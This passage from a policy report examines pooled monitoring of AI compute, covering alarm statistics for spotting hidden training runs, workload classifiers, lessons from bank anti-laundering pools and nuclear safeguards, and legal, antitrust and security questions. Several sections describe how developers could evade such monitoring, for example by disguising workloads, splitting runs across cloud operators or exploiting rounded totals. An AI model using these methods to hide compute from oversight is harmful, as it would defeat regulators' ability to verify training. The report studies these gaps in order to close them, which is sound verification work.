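even if nobody was training. If two of the sites were training without concealment, they would produce about 553 true alarms, and the honest sites about 570 false ones. An inspector who followed up a random alarm would be slightly more likely than not to find nothing.

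However, an honest site would have about three alarms a day, compared with about 276 at a site that was training. The monitor should therefore judge whole runs by combining the evidence from many windows at the same site.

Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no dominant training run. They convert the result into a number that is above 1 if the window scored higher than about three-quarters of the simulated windows, and below 1 otherwise. The monitor multiplies these numbers together as windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores 99 percent of the simulated windows contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough. If the windows are independent, an honest site has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever triggering an alarm.

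In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, this test raised three false alarms. At that rate, a pool of 200 sites that restarted the test every day would have a false alarm about once every three days. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 200,000 could reduce the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the pool on any given day to about 1 in 1,000. The site in the example would then need eight high-scoring windows in a row to trigger an alarm instead of five, or 40 minutes instead of 25.

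Real false alarms would probably be less independent than this. A site with a cooling system or scientific workload that has a rhythm similar to training might score highly all day, and combining the windows would only make the monitor more confident in the wrong answer. An alarm should therefore lead to a request for the site's job log, and perhaps a rerun of some of the declared work, before any accusation.

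This problem is much larger for chip-level monitoring. Kimpson's small test had one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would produce 2.7 million false alarms a day. A monitor would have to combine evidence across chips as well as over time, or watch only a sample of the chips.

Power readings from several sites might also help a pooled monitor find a training run split between operators. If the sites exchange results at every step, their power use should rise and fall together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for electricity grid operators to detect such synchronised changes. In a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method detected 52 percent of the time windows with synchronised activity and raised false alarms in 20.8 percent of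 the others.

The method is not accurate enough to show that two sites are training the same model. The test may also overstate its accuracy, because Chaudhary and colleagues used correlations in the same power readings to decide which windows counted as synchronised. A run that combined results only occasionally, as in some methods for training across distant sites, would probably leave a weaker shared pattern. Comparing sites' power readings might still help a monitor decide which operators' records to examine together.

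### Training classifiers on several developers' data

None of these studies used labelled data from several commercial developers, so any benefit from pooling such data is an inference. The best evidence for it comes from Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifiers were often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre chips when trained on one consumer chip model. When they trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99 percent whichever model they left out. Variety in workloads and training software might help in the same way.

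Classifiers can fail on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One mistook all of the prompt processing for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but missed every window of one hidden training run. A monitor could not have predicted which result to expect from the classifiers' original data. Labelled examples from each developer could reveal such failures before anyone relied on the classifier, even if they did not fix them.

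Pooling examples of attempted concealment could be especially valuable because the classifiers in both chip-level studies were much better at detecting disguises they had been trained on than new ones. A monitor that discovered a disguise at one developer could add it to the training data and look for it at the others.

But the labels have to be true, because a developer that labelled some of its training as inference could teach the shared classifier to overlook such training at every site. The monitor could reduce this risk by supervising the recordings or rerunning a sample of the labelled jobs. Testing the classifier separately on each developer's verified data would also be safer, because a good average could hide a complete failure at one company.

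A shared classifier would also be a more attractive target, because one leak could weaken monitoring at every site in the pool. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier in their tests, workloads disguised using inside knowledge of it escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. The monitor could share example workloads with developers and researchers but keep the current classifier secret, and check the classifier's results against a separate method, such as the facility meter.

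## Results of pooled monitoring in banking and nuclear safeguards

Nobody is publicly known to have tested pooled monitoring on AI developers' real records, so the nearest evidence comes from fields that already combine inspection data. Banking has the most relevant measurements. A money launderer can move funds through several banks, each of which sees only its own transactions, much as a developer can split a training run across cloud operators. Nuclear inspectors cannot provide detection rates, but they have decades of experience with governments that might lie to them.

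### Simulations of pooled bank records

The most detailed test is *Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They planted money-laundering schemes in the data, so they knew which accounts were involved. They then compared what detection software could find with data from one institution, one country, and all six countries.

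Separate institutions that used fixed rules, the usual method, found at most 25 percent of the launderers, while the best pooled arrangement found about 75 percent. BIS describes this as a threefold improvement, but the pooled arrangement also used newer software. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, apparently without pooling, so the software accounts for about half of the gain.

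| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate institutions, fixed rules | Up to 25 percent | – |
| Separate institutions, machine learning | Over 50 percent | 40 percent fewer |
| Shared model, but no shared payment data | Under 70 percent | 40 percent fewer |
| One pool per country | 60 percent | Nearly 80 percent fewer |
| One international pool | 75 percent | 80 percent fewer |

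Pooling reduced false alarms more than better software did. If separate institutions using rules had 1,000 false alarms, better software would cut them to about 600, and an international pool to about 200.

In the third arrangement, the institutions trained a detection model together but kept their payment records private. This helped each institution find more launderers among its own customers, but produced no fewer false alarms than separate machine learning. It could also miss links between accounts at different institutions. By analogy, AI developers that shared a workload classifier would still need to share records before a monitor could connect the parts of a split training run.

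The design of the simulation favoured pooling. The planted schemes were mostly complex networks of accounts, which BIS chose because they suited the project's aims. The data had no gaps, and every institution used the same format. BIS acknowledges that only real-world trials can show whether the methods are practical. In July 2025, the *Project Aurora* web page still carried BIS's call for case studies for a second phase meant to lead to such trials.

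BIS's *Project Hertha*, a later project with the Bank of England, gives a better estimate of what pooling adds, because it used equivalent software with and without pooling. It simulated 308 million payments over a year among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. Each bank knew a lot about its own customers. The operator of the payment system could see payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, with codes in place of names. Every system flagged 1 percent of accounts, so none could improve its detection rate just by flagging more.

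On their own, the banks found 44 percent of the illicit accounts and the payment operator found 39 percent. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their software, they found 49 percent. For types of scheme that were new to the software, the banks' detection rate rose from 33 to 41 percent. Pooling helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed electronic payments with cash.

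The comparison in Project Hertha is similar to one between an auditor with deep access to one AI developer and a monitor with a few facts about all developers. If the project's results carried over to compute, pooled monitoring would be useful alongside separate audits but a poor replacement for them.

Hertha also found that software the payment operator trained on confirmed cases caught 39 percent of illicit accounts. Software that only looked for unusual patterns caught 6 percent, and more than 90 percent of its alerts were false. Banks have many confirmed cases to learn from. There is no comparable collection of hidden training runs, although a compute monitor could stage some. Until it has good examples, the monitor should probably put more weight on mismatches between records than on unusual-looking activity.

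A transfer between two banks leaves a record at each, so one bank's record can be checked against the other's. The banks usually have no stake in the laundering. For rented chips, the cloud operator's bill provides a similar independent record. A developer that owns its data centre has no such counterparty, so its compute is more like cash. In the simulations, the suspects were the banks' customers, and the banks' records were accurate by design. The results are therefore relevant to cloud operators that pool records about their customers, but they provide little evidence about a pool whose own members may falsify what they submit.

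BIS also emphasises common identifiers, which compute monitoring could easily adopt. The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company, linked to public data about who owns the company. If cloud operators recorded this code for every large customer, a monitor could use it to link a developer's subsidiaries.

### The Dutch banks' pool

Five banks, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to look for patterns in their combined payments that none of them could see alone, according to its chief executive, Siegers, in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that the banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. But PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach*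 (2024) says that TMNL was monitoring only business customers at that point, and that it replaced their identities with codes.

The banks kept running their own monitoring systems alongside the pool. They also initially planned not to tell TMNL what their investigations found, for fear of tipping off suspects, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. Hertha's results suggest that this would have seriously handicapped the pool, because it could not have learned which of its alerts were correct.

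No detection or false-alarm rate for TMNL appears to be public. I-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* reports Siegers as saying that some alerts led banks to file reports, which led the authorities to investigate further. This is some evidence that the pool found real suspects, but it doesn't show how many the banks would have missed on their own.

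Even a scheme that published all its results would struggle to calculate its detection rate, because nobody knows how much laundering goes unnoticed. DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026) reports that the Dutch national audit office estimates that criminals launder €15 billion to €20 billion in the Netherlands each year, but considers it unclear whether bank checks in general work. A compute monitor could partly avoid this problem by asking a cooperative developer to hide an agreed workload, then seeing whether its inspectors found it. Enough of these tests would give the monitor a detection rate, though only for the kinds of violation it had thought to stage.

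TMNL's main difficulty was legal. A Dutch bill would have let banks pool all their customers' transactions, except private individuals' payments below €100. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called this mass surveillance by a banking dragnet. A campaign group also asked the central bank to act against the five banks for giving monitoring work to TMNL, which the group considered unlawful under existing rules (Human Rights in Finance.EU's *In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB* (2024)).

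The European Union then agreed a regulation with common rules for all member states. A Dutch government comparison of the two laws, *verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, explains that the EU version limits pooling to higher-risk customers and those whose risk the bank has yet to determine. Supervisors must also check the arrangement before a bank joins. The EU rules are broader in other respects, since they let other regulated businesses take part and allow the pool to include information about who owns a company.

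The Dutch finance minister told parliament in April 2024 that TMNL could continue if it met all the EU requirements. His answers, in Van der Lee and Van Weyenberg's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister* (2024), also show that the Netherlands alone had expressly asked for national governments to keep the choice. Three months later, the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation, and to explore one that would comply (O'Donoghue, in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* describes this more mildly, as TMNL adapting its business to the new rules.

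Limiting a pool to suspicious customers protects everyone else's privacy, but it removes much of the reason for pooling. Suppose a scheme uses one account at each of four banks, and each bank independently has a 30 percent chance of classifying its account as high-risk. The pool needs at least two of the accounts to see a connection between them. The chance that it has two or more is

1 − 0.7^4 − (4 × 0.3 × 0.7^3) = 35 percent

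and the chance that it has all four is below 1 percent. A compute monitor would have the same problem if operators gave it records only for customers above a reporting threshold.

The privacy objection is weaker for compute, because a pool of cloud invoices and chip inventories would cover fairly few companies, whereas the Dutch bill covered most of a country's payments. The objection would become strong again if the monitor collected transcripts of customers' questions to an AI model. Given TMNL's history, the legal basis should still come first, because five willing banks with a working system could not keep it going once the law changed.

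### Nuclear material accounts and borrowed stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Unlike the banking projects, it has to allow for the possibility that whoever supplies the records is cheating. Its basic check is a material balance for each plant or part of a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

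A nuclear plant that starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 120 and ships 90 should have 530 left. If inspectors find 527, they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 3 kilograms. A compute monitor has to make a similar judgement about any share of compute use it can't explain.

Nuclear safeguards use physical measurement as their independent source of truth. Inspectors can weigh the closing stock, measure its radiation, send samples to a laboratory, and repeat the measurements if they doubt the results. A monitor of AI compute can count chips in the same way, but it cannot measure a GPU-hour afterward, because only records and traces remain once the chip has done the work. Meters and cryptographic commitments therefore have to be in place before the work begins.

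When one country exports nuclear material to another, both governments report the shipment, and the IAEA also checks the two reports for differences. Neither country's inspectors could make this comparison using only their own records.

A plant with missing material might borrow some from another plant before an inspection. Suppose two plants should each have 100 identical fuel assemblies, but one has lost 10. If inspectors visit on different days, the plants could move 10 assemblies between them and show 100 each time. If inspectors visit both on the same day, they will find only 190. The IAEA can therefore carry out simultaneous inspections of plants that hold similar material. It also uses cameras and tamper-evident seals to detect movement between visits, and makes some inspections at short notice or at random times.

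Simultaneous counts would expose borrowed chips in the same way, but seals would be less practical. Nuclear fuel can stay in storage untouched for years, whereas a working cluster needs constant repairs. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues report, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 hardware failures a day, and many of them would give staff a legitimate reason to open a sealed rack. Cameras or electronic identity checks would cause less disruption.

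### Iraq's undeclared programme

These methods can reveal little about places that inspectors do not visit. Before 1991, for example, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material, most of which was at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors accounted for this material and reported no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at undeclared sites.

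The scale of the programme emerged after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They could visit undeclared sites, take samples and examine documents, and other governments gave them intelligence about where to look. Before the war, the IAEA had a legal right to request special inspections beyond the declared locations, but it had little information about where to request them.

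Inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme mainly because the accounts they were checking left out most of the relevant activity. The programme did not depend on falsifying those accounts. A compute monitor that checked only declared data centres would similarly miss training runs at undeclared ones.

Violations also occurred at declared sites. Iraq secretly irradiated undeclared material in a reactor under inspection and separated a small amount of plutonium from the material. The compute equivalent is an undeclared training run on declared chips, which a chip inventory would not reveal.

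After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb with highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. It planned to use the fuel before inspectors could discover that it was missing, but the war interrupted the work. Inspections can give timely warning only if the gap between them is shorter than the time needed to misuse the material. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach the European compute threshold in about three days, so a monitor that wanted to intervene before a training run finished would need continuous measurements instead of occasional visits.

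### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA responded by making more use of its existing powers and by introducing a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. Its board approved the standard text in 1997. The protocol requires governments to declare more of the activities that support a nuclear programme, so that inspectors have a better chance of noticing omissions.

| Added by the protocol | Nearest equivalent for AI compute |
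|---|---|
| Declarations of nuclear research, equipment manufacturing and all buildings on a nuclear site | Declarations of chip purchases, data-centre construction and all buildings on a site |
| Reports of exports of specialised equipment, which the importing government must confirm on request | Chip makers' sales records, checked against buyers' inventories |
| Short-notice access beyond the usual inspection points, including some places with no declared nuclear material | Access to unlisted rooms and suspected data centres |
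| Wider use of swabs to detect traces of nuclear material | No close equivalent |

The second row is the clearest case for pooling, because an importer could hide a purchase only if the exporter also left it out of its records. Chips may pass through several resellers after the first sale, so the monitor would need the resellers' records too.

Environmental swabs are harder to replace. Nuclear work can release microscopic particles that may stay on surfaces long after the equipment has gone, and a laboratory can often tell from them what kind of work took place. An AI developer, however, can copy a finished model to another site and erase the chips' memory. An electricity company's old meter readings are perhaps the nearest equivalent to swabs, because they are physical measurements that the developer cannot later erase, but they would not show what the power was used for.

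The protocol lets inspectors go outside declared sites only for the purposes it lists, and governments can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. It applies only to governments that have agreed to it. No one can calculate how much the protocol has improved detection, because the number of secret programmes that inspectors have missed is unknown.

The IAEA's findings reflect this difference in access. For a country with a standard safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency concludes at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, it requires that the protocol be in force and that its inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

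## Who could hold the shared records

The IAEA can compare an exporting country's report with the importing country's because both governments have agreed to send it their records. No institution has a similar right to the compute records of AI developers and their suppliers. A nonprofit could collect them under contract, an industry body could make sharing them a condition of membership, or a regulator could require them by law. Alternatively, each developer could keep its own auditor, and the auditors could exchange agreed summaries.

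### Current and proposed legal powers

The European Commission probably has the strongest powers over compute records so far. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires developers to notify it when a model meets the compute threshold. Under Article 53, they must also keep technical documentation for their general-purpose models and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the number of FLOP used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Article 91 lets the Commission request any further information it needs to check compliance. If a developer replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

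These powers would let the Commission compare developers' declared figures, but the documentation covers individual models, so it leaves out anything else a developer used its chips for. Article 91 requests also go to the model's developer, not to the cloud operator that billed for the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers could verify usage without seeing proprietary information, but the Commission would need their cooperation. It could instead ask the developer for its copy of the bill, but this would be weaker evidence because the developer might have altered it.

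California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable right to compute records. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false GPU-hour total might not violate this rule unless it misled people about that risk.

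Neither law requires an outside audit of compute. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 mentions auditors but is voluntary. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Each also agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

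National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence, methods or reporting. Companies do not have to publish the audit results. The controls concern how models behave, so an auditor could satisfy the accord without asking for a job log.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would have to give the verifier any unredacted records it reasonably needed, along with access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send the same report to the developer and the department. The report would have to describe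 any important limits on the verifier's access.

The FRONTIER Act addresses safety practices, and its verification rules do not mention combining several developers' records. But the Commerce Department could request every verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. If verifiers collected compute records, the department could compare them and become a pooled monitor. It would still lack the operators' bills, because only developers must open their records to verifiers.

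The bill's prospects are uncertain. It was referred to committee on 23 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The office of the bill's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill could also change the duties that SB 53 now imposes.

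### Four possible holders

| Holder | Who can compel records | Who pays | Who may publish | Who is liable for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit under contract | Nobody, beyond what the developer has agreed to | Donors or developers | The nonprofit, within the contract's limits | The developer, for breach of contract |
| Industry body | The body, but only from members | Members | The body, under rules its members approve | The member, through fines or expulsion |
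| Regulator | The regulator, within its jurisdiction | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The regulator, subject to confidentiality law | The developer, through legal penalties |
| Separate auditors exchanging summaries | Each auditor, only from its own client | Each developer, for its own audit | The auditors, but only the agreed summaries | Each developer, for its own figures |

A nonprofit could start soonest, because it needs only the developers' consent. But it would have little leverage if they changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, for example, agreed to evaluate an OpenAI model in five business days but got only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted advises that at least 20 business days are often necessary. A compute monitor could also have too little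 time if a developer delivered three months of job logs a few days before the monitor's report was due.

Funding is another weakness. In a report that NPR cites, METR disclosed that it gets free use of AI companies' models but otherwise takes no payment from them. It acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose for an embedded evaluation team, also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies under a separate business relationship. Neither arrangement shows that an evaluator has softened its findings, but a pooled monitor would need the trust of several competitors, so a close relationship with one of them would be a serious problem.

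In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that if each company contributed 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a leading company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Four such companies would contribute $40 million to $200 million. Shavit estimates that worldwide chip inspections would require 232 inspectors, who would cost about $70 million a year if each cost $300,000 including overheads. The fund could therefore pay for substantial monitoring, although it would also have to cover other safety assessments. The fund would make payment more independent, but it would not give assessors any new right to records.

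An industry body could set the same reporting rules for all its members. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises US brokers. FINRA can demand records from brokers because US law requires most of them to join, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and, according to Fortune (2026), no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body. An AI version would therefore need the SEC's involvement or a new law to get similar powers.

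Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the other two companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

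李's Chinese summary of the anonymous report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned functions of the safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up. These are supporting outside tests, setting rules for reporting incidents, accrediting auditors and clarifying how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments. The list does not include collecting compute records. The planners had not settled the membership rules and did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, so a pool based on this organization could start with a large gap in its records.

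Of the four, only a regulator could demand records from an unwilling developer. With the right law, it could also demand them from cloud operators and chip makers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal AI agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Australia announced plans in November for a regulator that would enforce independent evaluation and incident reporting, with "significant penalties" for non-compliance. But the government has not published draft legislation or decided which companies the rules would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

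The regulator's main limitation is jurisdiction. A US regulator could demand an American cloud operator's records but might have trouble getting a Malaysian operator's. EU law allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, so two regulators could combine their records. Developers might resist this, especially if they feared that a foreign government would use the records to help its own companies.

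Separate auditors could catch some false records by sharing only total GPU-hours, without revealing any individual job to a competitor's auditor. In the earlier example, an operator hid 12 million of developer A's GPU-hours by adding them to developer B's bill. The auditors could expose this by comparing the 92 million GPU-hours that the operator claimed to have sold B with the 80 million in B's log.

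The auditors must agree in advance on what to exchange. If the agreed summary gave each developer's GPU-hours but not its dates of use, the auditors could not check whether four sites were active at the same time. They would have to negotiate again, perhaps with the developer they suspected. Each auditor would also be responsible only for its own client's figures, so nobody would have a clear duty to investigate if the combined total looked wrong.

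### Competition law and the September lawsuit

Competition law is an obstacle because a compute pool would collect much of the information that a cartel needs. When rival companies agree to limit their output, each has a reason to cheat, so the agreement is more stable if they can check one another's production. A pool that showed each developer how much compute the others used for training would make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce, whether its purpose was safety or profit.

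This risk became more concrete in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Associated Press reported that the case relies on the company leaders' public support for a slowdown. The filing alone doesn't prove that the companies made such an agreement, but a shared system for checking each company's pace would probably strengthen future plaintiffs' arguments.

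Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to cooperate on pacing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. The Center for AI Safety says the White House accord might serve as the waiver, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord seems a weak protection for a compute pool. It might make the Justice Department less likely to sue, but it did not change the law, and customers can bring antitrust cases themselves.

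A formal antitrust exemption would give companies more certainty, but it might protect agreements that have little to do with safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish companies that agree to limit their own compute from companies that give records to a monitor checking a limit set by law. The second is much easier to defend because the companies have not agreed on the limit among themselves.

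Keeping members from seeing one another's records would also help. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs in health care, which companies in other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 percent. The agencies withdrew the policy, so following these rules would no longer guarantee protection, but a cautious pool might still use them to decide what to publish.

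A pool of four developers would fail the five-member test. A pool of five could publish the average unexplained share, but readers would not know whether one member had a serious problem. These restrictions need not reduce the monitor's coverage, because competition law mainly covers what competitors learn. The monitor could examine each company's current records and publish only old averages. However, the public would have to trust the monitor, and honest developers would lose most of the publicity that gives them a reason to disclose their results.

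An independent administrator could help keep the shared records from competitors, which would be harder for an industry body run by the developers. Koivula and Tlaie recommend an independent administrator for their assessment fund, partly for antitrust reasons. 李 reports concern within the industry that the planned standards body could create a new barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. If membership required expensive compute monitoring, a small developer might have grounds to complain even if the records stayed secret.

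### Leaks to competitors

Developers also worry that someone who has compared several companies' logs for the monitor could later work for one of them. A developer might accept this risk with its own auditor but not with someone who also visits its rivals.

One way to protect each company's secrets is to keep the records in an isolated room, with no network connection and a ban on taking copies out. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site review and restrict note-taking during their annual compliance audits. But if every company has its own room, the records are harder to pool. An inspector who cannot take one developer's records into another's building has to compare them from memory, or compare only the totals that both developers allow out.

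A single shared room would avoid this problem but limit how much the monitor could read. Suppose four developers each log 5,000 jobs in a quarter, and six analysts can each review 20 jobs a day for 60 working days. They would review 7,200 of the 20,000 jobs, or 36 percent. If they began with the largest jobs, they might cover most of the compute, but they could miss a training run split into many small jobs. Software could search the remaining logs inside the room if the developers trusted it.

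Coarse totals reveal less and need no special room. Operators and developers could round their GPU-hours before sending them to the monitor. The monitor then loses the ability to see small mismatches, since a bill and a log could round to the same number even though they differed by almost a full rounding unit:

| GPU-hours rounded to the nearest | Largest hidden mismatch, in H100-hours | Training it could contain at 40 percent utilisation |
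|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Just under 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 million | Just under 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 million | Just under 100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Rounding to the nearest 10 million GPU-hours could therefore hide a run above the European threshold. Hidden mismatches add up across operators, so if a developer rented from four, they could total nearly 40 million GPU-hours, enough for about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The monitor should ask for totals rounded more finely than the legal threshold alone would suggest, or have the developer's auditor check the exact figures and report whether they match.

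The monitor could find customers that use several operators by matching encrypted identifiers. Each operator would turn its customers' legal entity identifiers into codes, and the monitor would look for codes that appeared on more than one list. The operators would need to make these codes with a secret key that the monitor did not have. Legal entity identifiers are public, so if the operators used an ordinary hash, anyone could hash the whole list and find out which company each code belonged to. Alternatively, the operators could use private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

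This works well for chip serial numbers, because a chip has the same number whoever lists it. It is less reliable for companies. The developer that split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four operators might have used one subsidiary for two of its accounts and a different subsidiary for each of the others. The codes would then connect only two of the four parts, and the monitor would see 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold. To connect all four, someone who knew who owned the subsidiaries would have to assign them a common code before the encryption.

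### Intruders and candour

Shared records would be a more valuable target for intruders than any single auditor's files. They might show where most large clusters are, who owns them, and which ones are training new models. A foreign intelligence agency could find the combined records useful even if it already knew something about each company.

Pooling does not necessarily increase the average loss. Suppose four separate auditors each have a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, and a pooled monitor would have the same chance. The separate auditors would have about an 8 percent chance of at least one breach, which would normally expose only one developer, while the pool would have a 2 percent chance of a breach that exposed all four. Either way, an average of 0.08 developers would be exposed a year. But intruders would probably try harder to break into the pool, so it would need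 better security than the separate auditors just to match them. It could afford to spend more on security, since it would have one system to protect instead of four.

A thief would learn much less if the monitor stored only totals and hashes and left the detailed logs with the developers. The monitor could still use the hashes to detect whether a developer had later changed its log. However, it could not search the logs for connections it had not thought of. It would have to ask a developer to open particular records, which might reveal its suspicions and give the developer time to prepare an explanation.

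Deleting old records would also limit what an intruder could take, but a hidden training run can be spread over many months. If the monitor deleted everything after 90 days, it could no longer add up small amounts of unexplained compute over a year. Keeping the totals and deleting the detailed logs would preserve most of the compute accounting but make old mismatches harder to investigate.

Developers may also become less candid if they know that their competitors' monitor will see what they write. An engineer might tell a trusted auditor that a job log is unreliable, but be reluctant to write this in a shared database. METR's access to staff has been valuable, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, an experienced AI auditor, who thinks access to people matters more than access to documents. If pooling discouraged such conversations,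 the monitor could understand the records less well even though it had more of them.

The simplest remedy is to pool only records that companies already produce for other reasons, such as bills, chip inventories and shipment records. Interviews and research plans would stay with each developer's own auditor. Whoever holds the pool could then check how many GPU-hours each company used, but not what the work was for. This arrangement would work much better for finding undeclared compute than for enforcing a limit on capabilities research.

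The law could also bar a regulator from using voluntarily reported mistakes to punish a company. Australia's announcement includes no such protection for incident reports, an omission Piper Alderman considers notable. For compute records, the protection should cover honest corrections but not deliberate falsification. Otherwise a developer could submit false figures and correct them only if the monitor became suspicious.

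### When better assurance reveals more

A monitor's legitimate findings can reveal secrets even if the monitor is honest and its computers are secure. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, makes this argument about a possible agreement between the United States and China. Under the agreement, each country would declare any training run above a certain size, and a jointly governed secretariat would check chip records and investigate anything suspicious.

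To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, the secretariat might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, and how heavily the site used them. The answers would also show how quickly a country could gather compute for an emergency and which sites might be doing military work. Asking fewer questions would protect those secrets but leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

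A similar problem affected negotiations for a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, but inspectors could also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

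Even totals can reveal a lot if the monitor reports them often. If a developer with a million H100s moved 300,000 of them from serving customers to training for 30 days, weekly figures would show the share of chips used for training rising by 30 percentage points, then falling about four weeks later. A rival could use this to estimate when the new model would be ready. A quarterly total would rise by only 10 points, the same as if 100,000 chips had been training for the whole quarter. But the run could use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, and a government that wanted warning of it might not receive the quarterly figure until the run was over.

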